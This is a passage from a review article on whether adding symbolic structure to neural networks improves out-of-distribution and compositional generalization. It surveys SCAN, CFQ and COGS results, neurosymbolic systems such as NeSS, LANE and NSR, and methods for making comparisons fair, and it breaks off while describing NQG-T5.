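# Does adding symbolic structure improve out-of-distribution generalization?

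## The claim and how it can be tested

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. A neural network learns from examples through a training procedure that adjusts its numerical weights, often billions of them, until its outputs match the right answers. A symbolic program needs no examples because it applies rules that a person has written, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". Networks can handle photographs and ordinary prose, for which nobody has managed to write the rules. Correct rules apply even to cases their author never saw. People who build neurosymbolic systems want both advantages, and they promise, among other gains, better results on inputs unlike the training data.

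Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means being right on test inputs that come from a different distribution than the training inputs. For example, a network trained on three-digit sums faces an OOD test when it is given nine-digit sums. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that explicit rules, relations and reusable components could help with unfamiliar combinations of familiar elements. They cite some encouraging results, such as neurosymbolic training that carried over from short sums to longer ones, and from fewer disks to more in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They add that the benefit depends on whether the encoded knowledge still holds in the new setting.

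Symbolic structure here means discrete symbols, rules, programs or fixed module layouts that a system must use to compute its answer. A neurosymbolic system uses both a learned neural part and an explicit symbolic part to produce its answer. An end-to-end neural system is a single network trained from input to answer, with no explicit symbolic part. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, makes a similar distinction. Under its definition, looking up documents or calling a tool does not make a system neurosymbolic unless the system produces something like a query or a program that an explicit procedure then runs or checks. So a chatbot that reasons in prose is end-to-end neural, but the same chatbot becomes neurosymbolic when it writes a script and takes its answer from the script's output.

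### Where the claim comes from

The argument was originally about human minds. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the then fashionable view that networks of simple connected units could model thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorized English from an enormous phrase book could have such gaps, since one can learn any page without the others. Real speakers don't, they argued, because they know the pattern noun phrase, verb, noun phrase and which words fit where, and they use that same knowledge to understand both sentences. They argued that the same holds for thoughts, so mental representations must have parts, and thinking must operate on how the parts fit together. A plain network doesn't have to work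 this way. It could have unrelated patterns of activity for the two thoughts, and so end up as what they called a "punctate" mind, a collection of unconnected abilities.

They conceded that a network might implement a symbolic system, but objected that connectionism did not explain why all minds are systematic. A network's perfect score on new sentences therefore does not refute them, nor does a poor score show that adding rules to the network would help. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists did build structured representations into networks, so the dispute could not be about structure as such.

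Machine-learning researchers now use "systematicity" more narrowly, to mean the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Benchmarks measure this ability, and the word has this meaning from here on. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, warn against inferring what happens inside a model from this behavior. For example, psychologists once tested whether animals grasp "same" and "different" by having them match pairs of shapes, and some animals passed just by responding to how varied each set was.

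In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made the most prominent recent attempt to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on many tiny invented languages. Some nonsense words stood for colored discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". Each training input contained a few translated examples and one untranslated string, which the network had to translate. Lake and Baroni reported that the network generalized as well as humans or better.

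Two groups then re-examined the network. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that the test was less novel than it looked, because 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of operations that also appeared in the 100,000 training episodes, if one ignores which nonsense word carries which meaning. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, changed the meaning of "three times" to other numbers. The network had been trained only on operations that produced two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once, which only requires giving the disc back. New versions trained without any rule of length four were unreliable at four, though their training included lengths three and five. These results are strong evidence against one network and one training recipe, but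 much weaker evidence about networks in general.

Lake also co-wrote the best statement of the opposing view, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). They argue that large modern networks combine ideas about as well as people do when both are judged by the same standard, and that people are not perfectly systematic either. They acknowledge that a misspelling or a change in capitalization can still cause a language model to make mistakes, and point out that these networks learn from data that symbolic systems generated.

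Other work suggests that ordinary networks develop symbol-like structure on their own. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found it in three families of networks and in large language models, and changing the structure altered the models' behavior as expected. The structure that develops seems to depend on the training data. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained some models on text in which particular tokens always played particular roles, then tested them with the roles reversed. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with a larger vocabulary passed no matter how skewed their training data was. An explicit rule set therefore has to outperform the same network trained on better data, which is a harder baseline to beat than the original network.

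### Four ways to add structure

The lightest way to add symbolic structure is to arrange neural modules in a fixed layout. To answer "is there a red cube left of the sphere?", the system connects four small networks, which in turn find the sphere, shift attention to its left, look for red cubes there, and report whether any were found. Each module learns its task from data, but the designer supplies the list of modules and usually the method for deciding how to connect them for a given question.

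In a second design, the designer also writes the rules. One network converts the picture into a list of objects with their colors, shapes and positions. This step is grounding, the mapping of raw input such as pixels or sentences to the symbols that the rules operate on. An executor, a fixed program or solver that applies rules to symbols and returns an answer, then does the counting and comparing. Some rule sets are specifications, formal statements of what a system must or must not do, for example that a car must stop at a red light. Marra and colleagues note that a system can provably satisfy its specification and still fail its user if the specification leaves something out. A network may also attach the wrong meaning to a symbol and still get the right answers, a fault known as a reasoning shortcut.

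A system can also learn rules from data. Differentiable inductive logic programming, for example, gives candidate rules adjustable weights, trains those weights like a neural network's, then keeps the rules with the highest weights and discards the network. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) recount in *Exactness at Inference* that a program learned this way from the integers 0 to 6 worked on integers of any size. The designer still chooses the language in which rules can be written, and the method cannot learn a rule outside that language.

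In the fourth route, now common with language models, a neural model writes a program for the problem and an interpreter runs it. The model can make mistakes, but the interpreter executes the program exactly as written. A person supplies little beyond the programming language, though the model will have been trained on a lot of other people's code.

Rocha and colleagues offer a useful rule for all such hybrids, which is that an answer inherits the limits of every learned component on the path that computes it. Even a perfect executor returns a wrong answer if it is given "blue" for a red cube. A network that only suggests which programs to try does not limit the answer in this way, because it is off that path. This criterion also classifies systems differently than their labels do. Logic tensor networks contain the full apparatus of first-order logic but fail the criterion, because learned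 networks still decide at test time whether each basic statement is true.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Test data can differ from training data in several ways, and a system can handle one kind of difference but fail on another. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) tests some of these separately.

New combinations are the classic case, and they are what the term "systematicity" refers to. They vary in difficulty. Vegner and colleagues revive a scale from the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley. At its lowest level, a familiar word appears in a new sentence, but in a grammatical position where the learner has met it before. At its highest level, the word appears in a position it never had in training. For example, the test sentence might be "Mary loves John" when "Mary" has only ever followed the verb in training.

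Length generalization is the ability to handle inputs or reasoning chains longer than any in training. One would expect rules to help most here, because an executor that applies a rule fifty times makes no more mistakes per step than one that applies it twice.

New wording or new images make grounding, the mapping from inputs to symbols, harder without changing the rules. Hupkes and colleagues test whether a model's output stays the same when a word is replaced by a synonym. A comparable visual test would use a photograph taken at dusk. A symbolic executor can't prevent grounding errors, because they occur before it runs.

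The last kind is a new dataset with a different vocabulary of concepts. Rules about colored blocks have no symbols for "umbrella" or "holding", so somebody has to add them. When a symbol is missing, a symbolic engine can abstain, while a network will always produce some answer. Abstaining is useful in practice, but as Rocha and colleagues observe, a benchmark that requires an answer scores an abstention the same as a mistake.

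Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, ran three such tests on number puzzles shown as images. They compared a system that refines its guesses over many steps under logical rules with a one-step system of the same family. Both learned to read the training digits with about 95% accuracy. When the clues were 0–4 in training and 5–9 in the test, the multi-step system solved 31 of 50 puzzles and the one-step system solved 4. After training on easier puzzles, they scored 36% and 4% on hard ones. On a switch from Sudoku to KenKen, which adds arithmetic, they scored 52% and 22%, with the researchers supplying the arithmetic rules at test time. Reading the symbols correctly was therefore not enough to generalize well. But both systems contain logic and neither is end-to-end neural, so the experiment cannot show whether a system with logic generalizes better than one without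 it.

### What makes a comparison fair

A hypothetical benchmark tests a machine that strings beads. Orders use four colors and the words "and" and "twice". The training data cover every order of the forms "red", "red twice" and "red and blue". The test consists of the sixteen orders of the form "red and blue twice". The benchmark's designer chose to apply "twice" only to the nearest color, so the right answer to that order is red, blue, blue. One team builds this rule into a parser, which scores 16 out of 16. Another team trains a network on the examples. The network repeats the nearest color on half the test orders and the whole order (red, blue, red, blue) on the rest, so it scores 8.

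Every word in the test appeared in training, so this is formally a test of systematicity, and the symbolic parser scored far higher than the network. But the training examples fit both readings. The parser's builders knew which one the test's author intended, and the network could not find out. If the author had chosen the other reading, the same parser would have scored 0 and the same network 8. The result shows only that a system built with the intended grammar does better than one that has to guess it.

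A better experiment would remove the rule about "twice" from the parser, leave it to choose between the two readings, and give both the parser and the network one example that settles the choice, such as "green and blue twice". If the parser gets the other fifteen orders right and the network has to train on half of them to catch up, the advantage can be credited to the structure. Woydt and colleagues found similar ambiguity in Lake and Baroni's languages, where some queries could be parsed in two ways but only one was counted as correct, although the examples hinted at the intended one.

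Both systems should therefore get the same information, including kinds that are easy to overlook, such as correct programs for the training questions, object labels for the training images, and a parser tuned on the test's own sentence patterns. Neither system should have the benchmark's generating rules built in. Some critics charge that hand-written rules sneak in the solution. Rocha and colleagues reply that a network also has assumptions, hidden in its architecture and training procedure, and that a list of rules can at least be read and disputed. That is true, but it doesn't justify a comparison in which the rules are the ones that generated the test, because those rules guarantee the score, while the general bias of a training procedure does not.

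When a system fails, or wins by less than expected, researchers can locate the errors with an oracle test, in which they replace one component's output with the correct one and run the rest as before. Suppose a system answers 60% of questions about new photographs correctly, but 97% when given a hand-checked list of the objects in each photograph. Then grounding errors account for the 37-point difference, and better rules would help little. Shahid and Rothe ran a similar test by giving a version of their system correct symbols. It scored 0.45 on satisfying the puzzle's constraints, while the version that had to read the images scored 0.76. They suspect that noisy symbols in training make the reasoning component more robust. But the version with correct symbols was trained separately, so we can't tell from its score how many of the full system's errors came from misreading images. Measuring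 that would require giving correct symbols to the full system without retraining it.

A test also needs suitable neural baselines. One kind isolates the effect of the symbolic structure. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (2026) compared its neurosymbolic system with a network that had the same image-processing layers but ordinary layers in place of the symbolic part, using the same 150 datasets and identical splits. The comparison network's median accuracy was above 98%, though some runs never converged. To judge whether the structure is worth adding, a test also needs a second kind of baseline, the strongest network currently available. Published baseline results are not always dependable. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports substantial inconsistencies between papers in the results for the same neural models on WN18RR, a standard benchmark.

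The size and release date of the pretrained model used for comparison also matter. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares Scallop, a neurosymbolic method that trains a specialized network for each task, with general-purpose pretrained models that receive only a prompt. The smallest of those models did worse than Scallop, so a study that tested only that model could have credited Scallop with an advantage that came only from its rival's small size. GPT-4 scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task in their 2023 paper, and several generations of language models have come out since.

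## Translating commands into actions: SCAN

SCAN is a collection of short English commands paired with the actions that carry them out. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced it to test whether ordinary neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar words. For example, a system that reads "walk twice" must write WALK WALK. Each command has exactly one correct answer, and a single wrong action makes the whole answer wrong. Because the input is already in words, perception and grounding errors can't affect the comparison, and the task tests only whether a system can find the rules and apply them.

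### One command by hand

The commands use thirteen words, and the answers use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). "Jump left" means turn left, then jump. "Opposite" doubles the turn, so "jump opposite left" is LTURN LTURN JUMP. "Around" makes the agent turn and act four times, completing a full circle. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them. "And" joins two phrases in the order given, while "after" swaps them, so "run after walk" is WALK RUN.

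The command "jump around right twice" translates to RTURN JUMP repeated eight times, or sixteen actions. "Jump right" translates to RTURN JUMP, "around" repeats that pair four times, and "twice" doubles the result.

The grammar allows no nesting. A command contains at most one "and" or "after", and each side of it contains at most one "twice" or "thrice", so the language is finite. There are 34 phrases without repetition, and each can appear alone or with "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102. Any of the 102 can be a whole command, and any two can be joined by "and" or "after", which adds 2 × 102 × 102 for a total of 20,910 commands. The longest output has 48 actions. A programmer could write a perfect interpreter in an afternoon, so SCAN is only interesting as a test of learning the rules from examples.

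### Four ways to hide part of the language

Researchers set the difficulty by choosing which commands to keep out of training, and each division into training and test commands is called a split. Lake and Baroni ran 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then write the actions one at a time, and repeated each run five times. For every split, they report the best configuration for that split and the best overall, a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that help it retain earlier words).

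The random split puts 80% of the commands in the training set and the rest in the test set. The best network on this split scored 99.8%, and the overall winner scored 99.7%. The winner still scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. The networks did generalize to unseen commands, but the task was easy because nearly every part of a test command also appears in training in a similar position. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this split tests only weak systematicity, the lowest level on Hadley's scale.

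In the length split, the training set contains the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions, and the test set contains the 3,920 that need 24 to 48. The best network on this split scored 20.8%, and the best network overall scored 13.8%. Almost all their correct answers were among the shortest in the test set. To check whether the networks were stopping too soon, Lake and Baroni ran an oracle test that made them continue to the correct length. The scores rose to 60.2% and 23.6%, so stopping early was only part of the problem.

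*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) traces much of the rest to one missing pattern. "Jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions, so commands containing a phrase of that form cannot appear in training, but they make up about 80% of the test commands. The length split therefore tests a particular new combination at least as much as it tests length.

The add-jump split is closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The training set repeats "jump" on its own many times and includes every command that doesn't involve jumping. The test set contains all the other commands with "jump", such as "jump twice". The best network on this split got 1.2% of these right, and the best network overall got 0.08%. Accuracy was much higher, at 90.3%, when the isolated phrase was "turn left", probably because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands like "walk left". Even then, a typical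 run got "jump right and turn left twice" right but failed on the simpler "jump right and turn left".

The add-jump test may be unfair. In *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019) point out that a learner who has never seen "jump" with an adverb could reasonably conclude that "jump twice" isn't a sentence in this language. Lake and Baroni acknowledge a similar problem, and tried adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. The network reached 38.3% accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands with 8 added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. It learned gradually, whereas a learner with a rule for "twice" would need only to find out that "jump" is a verb.

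*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) credits the around-right split to follow-up work by Loula and colleagues in 2018. Training includes "jump around left" and "walk right" but never "around right", so the learner has to notice that left and right behave alike. In *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions*, Liu, An and colleagues (2020) report that a standard recurrent network scored 2.5% on this split.

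### Three systems with symbolic parts

*Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) introduces NeSS, in which a neural network operates a small symbolic machine. The system stores pieces of the answer as discrete action sequences on a stack and in a memory. The machine has seven instructions, including ones that read a word, replace a word with an action, or join stored pieces. For "walk twice", the network reads "walk", replaces it with WALK, reads "twice", and issues a join instruction that lists the stored item two times, or three times for "thrice". The instruction is the same whether the item holds one action or eight, and the network never has to write the long answer itself.

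The training data contain only commands and answers, so NeSS has to search for a sequence of instructions that produces each answer. One solution always exists but is useless: reading the whole command and emitting the whole answer in a single step, much as an ordinary network would. To avoid it, the search favors solutions that build the answer from parts, and the training examples are presented in order of length. A separate component sorts words into categories. When two commands lead to the same sequence of instructions, it puts the words in matching positions into the same category, which is how it grouped "left" with "right" and "twice" with "thrice".

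NeSS scored 100% on all four splits in all five runs. Without the category component, two runs still reached 100%, but three fell to around 20% on the length split. Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to the order of operations in phrases like "jump around right thrice". The correct reading builds "jump around right" and repeats it three times, for 24 actions. The faulty reading takes "right thrice" first, adds the jump, and repeats the result four times, for 16. The faulty reading can fit every training example, including "turn around right thrice", which comes out as twelve right turns either way.

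This is the bead-stringing problem from the previous section in a real benchmark. NeSS finds the intended reading because its designers built in a preference for treating similar words alike. Most people would share that preference, but the plain networks lacked it.

In LANE, Liu and colleagues' system, a module called the Composer looks for a part of the command that can already be translated, and a second module, the Solver, translates it and saves the result as a variable. For example, once LANE has saved LTURN LTURN RUN as x and WALK as y, the command "run opposite left after walk twice" becomes "x after y twice". The Composer then picks out "y twice", and the Solver translates it to WALK WALK and saves that as the new y. This leaves "x after y", which translates to WALK WALK LTURN LTURN RUN. The Solver is itself a neural network, but it only handles short patterns, with discrete variables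 standing in for the parts already translated.

LANE learns by reinforcement, trying out decompositions and receiving a reward for good ones. One part of the reward measures how close the output is to the right answer, and the other favors variables over specific words, so "x twice" scores higher than "jump twice". LANE scored 100% on every split. It also scored 100% on three harder splits, in which the word combinations in training and test differ as much as possible. A plain recurrent network scored at most 6.5% on those three.

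Without the reward for general patterns, LANE dropped to 0% on around-right but kept its perfect scores on add-jump and length. Without a curriculum that starts from short commands, it scored 0% on every split, including the random one, because a system guessing at long answers almost never earns a reward. Sorting the examples by length adds no information about the language, so the curriculum doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the reward for general patterns is closer to a hint.

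*Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduces NSR, a system that represents a command as a tree. Each node holds a word, an abstract symbol for it, and the symbol's value, which in SCAN is an action sequence. A neural parser predicts which word depends on which. The meaning of each word is a short program that the system assembles from a fixed stock of primitives, such as "add one", "if", and a few list operations. During training, the system guesses a tree. If the tree gives the wrong answer, the system searches nearby trees, changing a symbol, a link or a program, until one gives the right answer. It then trains its components on the repaired tree.

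NSR also scored 100% on all four splits, with no special curriculum. It was not given the word categories, but after training its parser treated the five verbs as interchangeable, and did the same with "and" and "after". Its prior knowledge consists of two assumptions built into its design, that a command is a tree and that each word contributes one fixed program. SCAN's grammar fits both perfectly.

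The rule synthesizer by Nye and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues include in their comparison, shows most clearly how far prior knowledge can go. A network proposes whole grammars, and a search keeps one that reproduces the training examples. With the search, the synthesizer scored 100% on every split. Without it, the score was 13.3% even on the random split. But Nye and colleagues trained the network on grammars in nearly the same format as SCAN's, with four to nine rules for single words and three to seven for combining them. This training gave it much more of the solution in advance than anything built into NeSS or NSR.

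### Networks without an executor

Russin and colleagues changed the wiring of an ordinary network. One path translates each word without seeing its neighbors, and the other uses the whole command only to choose which word to attend to next, so "jump" produces JUMP wherever it appears. On add-jump, the median score over 25 runs was 91.0%, but the mean was 78.4% because some runs scored far lower. On length, the network scored 15.2%, no better than before the change. Another design, listed in Liu and colleagues' comparison, specifies in advance which words are interchangeable, verbs with verbs and directions with directions. It scored 99.1% on add-jump and 92.0% on around-right, but 15.9% on length.

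Data augmentation changes the training examples but not the network. The best-known method, GECA, replaces a fragment of one training command with a fragment from a similar one, so "jump" appears in new contexts during training. With GECA, the network scored 87% on add-jump and 82% on around-right.

Meta-learning trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. In Lake's 2019 version, the meanings of the four verbs change from task to task. "Jump" might mean RUN in one and LOOK in the next, so the network has to infer the meaning from the examples it receives instead of memorizing it. Chen and colleagues report that this method scored 99.95% on add-jump and 98.7% on around-right, but only 16.6% on length. The 2023 *Nature* network described in the previous section extends the method from shuffled verbs to whole invented languages. Its trouble with unfamiliar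 repetition counts looks like the same weakness that appears in the length score.

*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) combines training on random grammars with a library of reusable patterns, or schemas. Its system, MIRAGE, scored 99.59% on the full SCAN set without ever training on SCAN, and its scores were near-perfect on every split. A standard transformer that received the schema library as extra input, but had never learned to use it, improved little on the length split and got worse on some others.

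### SCAN in reverse

Some of these neural scores may depend less on systematic rules than they seem to. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, argue that overly simple models do well on SCAN because its answers have little internal structure. Each action depends on the phrase it translates and hardly at all on the actions before it. A network can therefore move a pointer along the command and translate it piece by piece.

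They tested this by cutting the connection that feeds a network its own previous output. On the turn-left split, the cut raised one network's score from 59.1% to 90.8%. They then reversed the dataset to make NACS, in which the network reads actions and must write a command that would produce them. Four left turns could be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and either counts as correct, but the network has to remember which one it has started to write. On the NACS version of turn-left, the same cut lowered the score from 55.9% to 16.9%. Even on the random split, the cut network was perfect on SCAN but got only 51.2% on NACS.

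This is a good reason to distrust a high score on turn-left. It matters less for length and add-jump, since the cut networks failed those too, at 17.8% and 0.7%. Chen et al., Liu et al. and Li et al. tested their symbolic systems on several other tasks, but not on NACS, and a perfect score on SCAN doesn't guarantee success at translating actions back into commands. Li et al. concede that NSR's programs are deterministic and can't represent a phrase with several valid translations, as NACS requires.

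### Language models

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted a language model to break each SCAN command into smaller ones and solve them in order, with each answer available for the next step. "Look around right thrice and walk" becomes "look right", then "look around right", then "look around right thrice", then "walk". Code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, got 99.7% on the length split this way. It got 16.7% with ordinary examples in the prompt, and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show worked steps but don't break down the command. All 13 errors with least-to-most prompting involved either "twice" or "thrice" following "around", or a confusion of "after" with "and".

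The model did this with 22 examples, compared with more than 15,000 for the trained systems, but those examples contained a lot of information about the task. The researchers wrote 8 to show how to take commands apart and 14 to show how to translate the pieces, intending the 14 to cover the meaning of every SCAN command. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) notes that so few are enough because the grammar is so small. One of the 8 is the "look around right thrice" breakdown above, which answers the question that the length split leaves open. The model also wrote its answers in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a script then expanded. The script was technically a small executor, but it wasn't essential, because with a few more examples the models could expand the shorthand themselves with 99.7% accuracy.

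Without that help, much newer models do badly. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two small open models on the length split itself. Llama-3.1-8B scored 11.9% and Qwen-2.5-7B 18.4%. Llama did slightly worse than Lake and Baroni's two-layer LSTM from eight years earlier, despite having eight billion parameters and extensive pretraining. Fu and Liu then added reinforcement learning, which scores the whole answer instead of each next token. The best scores rose to 23.4% and 22.7%, but the gains came mostly on commands not much longer than those in training, where the LSTM also had its few successes.

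Language models seem to be weakest at finding the rules. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models a few examples from SCAN and eight other datasets and found that, on average, the models did better answering directly than reasoning first. To see why, they tested finding a rule and applying it separately on a smaller task related to SCAN. Models were consistently better at applying a rule they had been given than at working it out from examples. They did both correctly on only 5.3% of the items, but their reasoning led to the right answer on 16.7%, so many correct answers came with a wrong rule.

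All of these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores don't show how well the strongest current models would do. A high score from one of the strongest models would be hard to interpret, though, because SCAN's grammar and all of its answers have been on the public web since 2018. Zheng and colleagues warn that models may have seen them in training.

| System | Length | Add-jump | Around-right | What its designers added |
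|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 13.8 | 0.08 | 2.5 | Nothing |
| Separate paths for meaning and order | 15.2 | 91.0 (median) | 28.9 | Network layout |
| GECA augmentation | – | 87 | 82 | Recombined training examples |
| Meta-learning (2019) | 16.6 | 99.95 | 98.7 | Tasks with shuffled verb meanings |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reinforcement learning | 23.4 | – | – | General pretraining |
| Rule synthesizer, with search | 100 | 100 | 100 | Grammars in SCAN's format |
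| NeSS | 100 | 100 | 100 | Stack machine, word categories, curriculum |
| LANE | 100 | 100 | 100 | Variables, reward for generality, curriculum |
| NSR | 100 | 100 | 100 | Trees, primitives for programs |
| Least-to-most prompting | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 22 examples that cover the grammar |

*Test accuracy in percent.*

### Is the structure necessary?

The right symbolic structure is enough to solve SCAN. A stack alone doesn't help much: a network with a differentiable stack, which imitates a stack with continuous numbers, scored 17.0% on SCAN's length test in Chen and colleagues' comparison. A perfect score on SCAN also doesn't guarantee success on other tasks. When Li and colleagues adapted NeSS to PCFG, an artificial task in which commands reverse, copy and join strings, it scored about 0%. They explain that its instructions can't express functions that take two arguments, and that its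 search fails with the larger vocabulary and longer sequences. Li and colleagues are a rival group, and Chen and colleagues might have adapted their own system better, but the explanation is specific and plausible. NSR scored 100% on PCFG, where the best transformer got 96% on new combinations and 85% on longer commands.

Whether structure is necessary depends on the split. It isn't for add-jump and around-right, since meta-learning solves both almost perfectly with no executor. On the length split, every system in the table that gets more than a quarter of the test right has either discrete machinery or a prompt that spells out the decomposition. This is weaker evidence for symbols than it seems, because the training data don't show that "thrice" works like "twice" after "around". NeSS gets this information from its word categories and the language model gets it from an example in the prompt,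 but a plain network trained on the length split has no source for it.

A fairer comparison is how many extra examples a network needs to make up for having no rules. Bastings and colleagues repeated Lake and Baroni's add-jump experiment with better-tuned networks. One network scored 58.2% on the remaining longer "jump" commands when training included one of them, 98.3% when it included 16, and 99.6% when it included 32. So on this split, the symbolic systems save a few dozen training examples out of more than 13,000.

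Needing fewer examples matters little in SCAN, which has four verbs and a program that generates examples automatically. It would matter more if every new word in a real vocabulary needed as many examples as a new SCAN verb. Lake and Baroni tested this on a small scale by teaching an English–French translation network the invented adjective "daxy" through 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy". The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", but all eight for "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions. Better tuning helped a lot here too, and Bastings and colleagues' network got 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences right. NeSS and NSR both scored 100%.

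## Whether the SCAN solutions carry over to realistic language

SCAN has thirteen words and a finite grammar, while people who query a real database use far more words and phrase the same request in many ways. The nearest realistic counterpart to SCAN is semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a formal expression that software can run, such as a database query. The output must be as exact as in SCAN, but the input is closer to ordinary English.

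### Two larger benchmarks

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 English questions about films, companies and the people connected with them. Each question comes with a query for Freebase, a large public database of facts. Placeholders stand in for names, as in the typical question "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" The query for this question lists four conditions, one for each pairing of a director with a film, so its structure differs from the question's.

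CFQ is realistic only by comparison with SCAN. A program generated its questions from 443 rules (SCAN has 38, counted the same way). One question asks whether five named films were all "executive produced, edited, directed, and written by a screenwriter's parent".

Each SCAN split hides one feature that its designers picked, such as length. Keysers and colleagues wanted a general measure of how new the test combinations are. They call the individual rules atoms and the combinations of rules compounds. A good split, in their view, has nearly the same atoms in training and test, in the same proportions, but compounds that differ as much as possible. They define compound divergence as

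D = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

where p is a compound's share of the training set, q is its share of the test set, and the sum runs over all compounds. (The shares are weighted to avoid counting overlapping compounds twice.)

Suppose half the training questions are like "Who directed Inception?" and half are like "Did Nolan produce Goldfinger?", while the test asks who produced a film or whether somebody directed one. Both sets contain the same question types and verbs in equal amounts, but they share no pairing of type and verb. Every term in the sum is zero, so the divergence is 1. If the two test pairings instead make up a tenth of the training questions, 5% each, the sum becomes 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.79, and the divergence drops to 0.21. With equal exponents of 0.5, it would drop only to 0.68. Keysers and colleagues chose unequal exponents because they care more about whether a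 compound appears in training than about how often it does.

The three hardest CFQ splits, called MCD for maximum compound divergence, have a compound divergence of about 0.70. Three standard networks trained on about 96,000 examples reached 97–99% accuracy on a random split of CFQ but only 15–19% on the MCD splits. Across the splits, compound divergence predicted accuracy far better than differences in length did.

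In COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020), models translate sentences into logical formulas instead of queries. "Hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and as an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Standard networks scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentences and 16–35% on the new ones.

A system could score 86% on COGS while failing every test that requires a new sentence structure. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) counts 18 of the 21 equally sized COGS test categories as lexical, meaning that a new word goes into a familiar structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes these as learning to fill fixed templates. Only the other three need new structures, such as "The cake on the table burned" when training attached phrases like "on the table" only to objects. *ReCOGS*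 (2023) also found that three incidental details of the required formulas greatly affect scores, so some failures on COGS are probably caused by the notation.

### A SCAN specialist on CFQ

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, used CGPS to represent the methods inspired by SCAN. CGPS is almost identical to Russin and colleagues' two-path network. It had scored 98.8% on add-jump, but on CFQ's MCD splits it scored 7.1%, well below an ordinary transformer's 17.8%. It also scored only 2.0% on MCD splits made from SCAN itself, so CFQ's larger vocabulary can't fully explain the drop.

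Pretraining on ordinary text helped more. Furrer and colleagues tested T5, Google's family of pretrained transformers. The smallest T5 scored 21.4% on CFQ when trained from scratch and 28.0% when it started from its pretrained weights. The largest, with 11 billion parameters, reached 40.9%. A mid-sized T5 scored 99.5% on add-jump. But pretraining lowered scores on SCAN's length split, and on CFQ it helped only with lengths that had appeared in training. Furrer and colleagues suspect that pretraining mainly helps by teaching the network which words can replace one another.

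CGPS has no symbolic part, so its failure is evidence against one network layout, not against the systems with executors. Furrer and colleagues expected that LANE and the rule synthesizer would need substantial changes to work on CFQ, but did not test them. Several of LANE's designers later built LeAR, which learns a grammar-like structure for each sentence. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* lists it at 90.9% on CFQ and 97.7% on COGS. The general idea therefore worked on a larger benchmark, but only after a redesign.

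### A learned grammar backed by a network

CFQ and COGS still have a hidden grammar for a system to find, but questions from real people may not. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) tested NQG-T5, a hybrid of a learned grammar and T5, on both kinds of data.

The grammar starts with one rule for every training example. On SCAN, "walk twice" → WALK WALK and "run twice" → RUN RUN would be separate rules. The algorithm then looks for a general rule that makes others unnecessary. Adding "X twice" → X X lets it delete both, since it already has rules for "walk" and "run". It keeps a change if that lowers the sum of the grammar's size and a penalty for ambiguity. The penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of a question's derivations that give the right query, so a question with the right query in half its derivations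 adds one bit.

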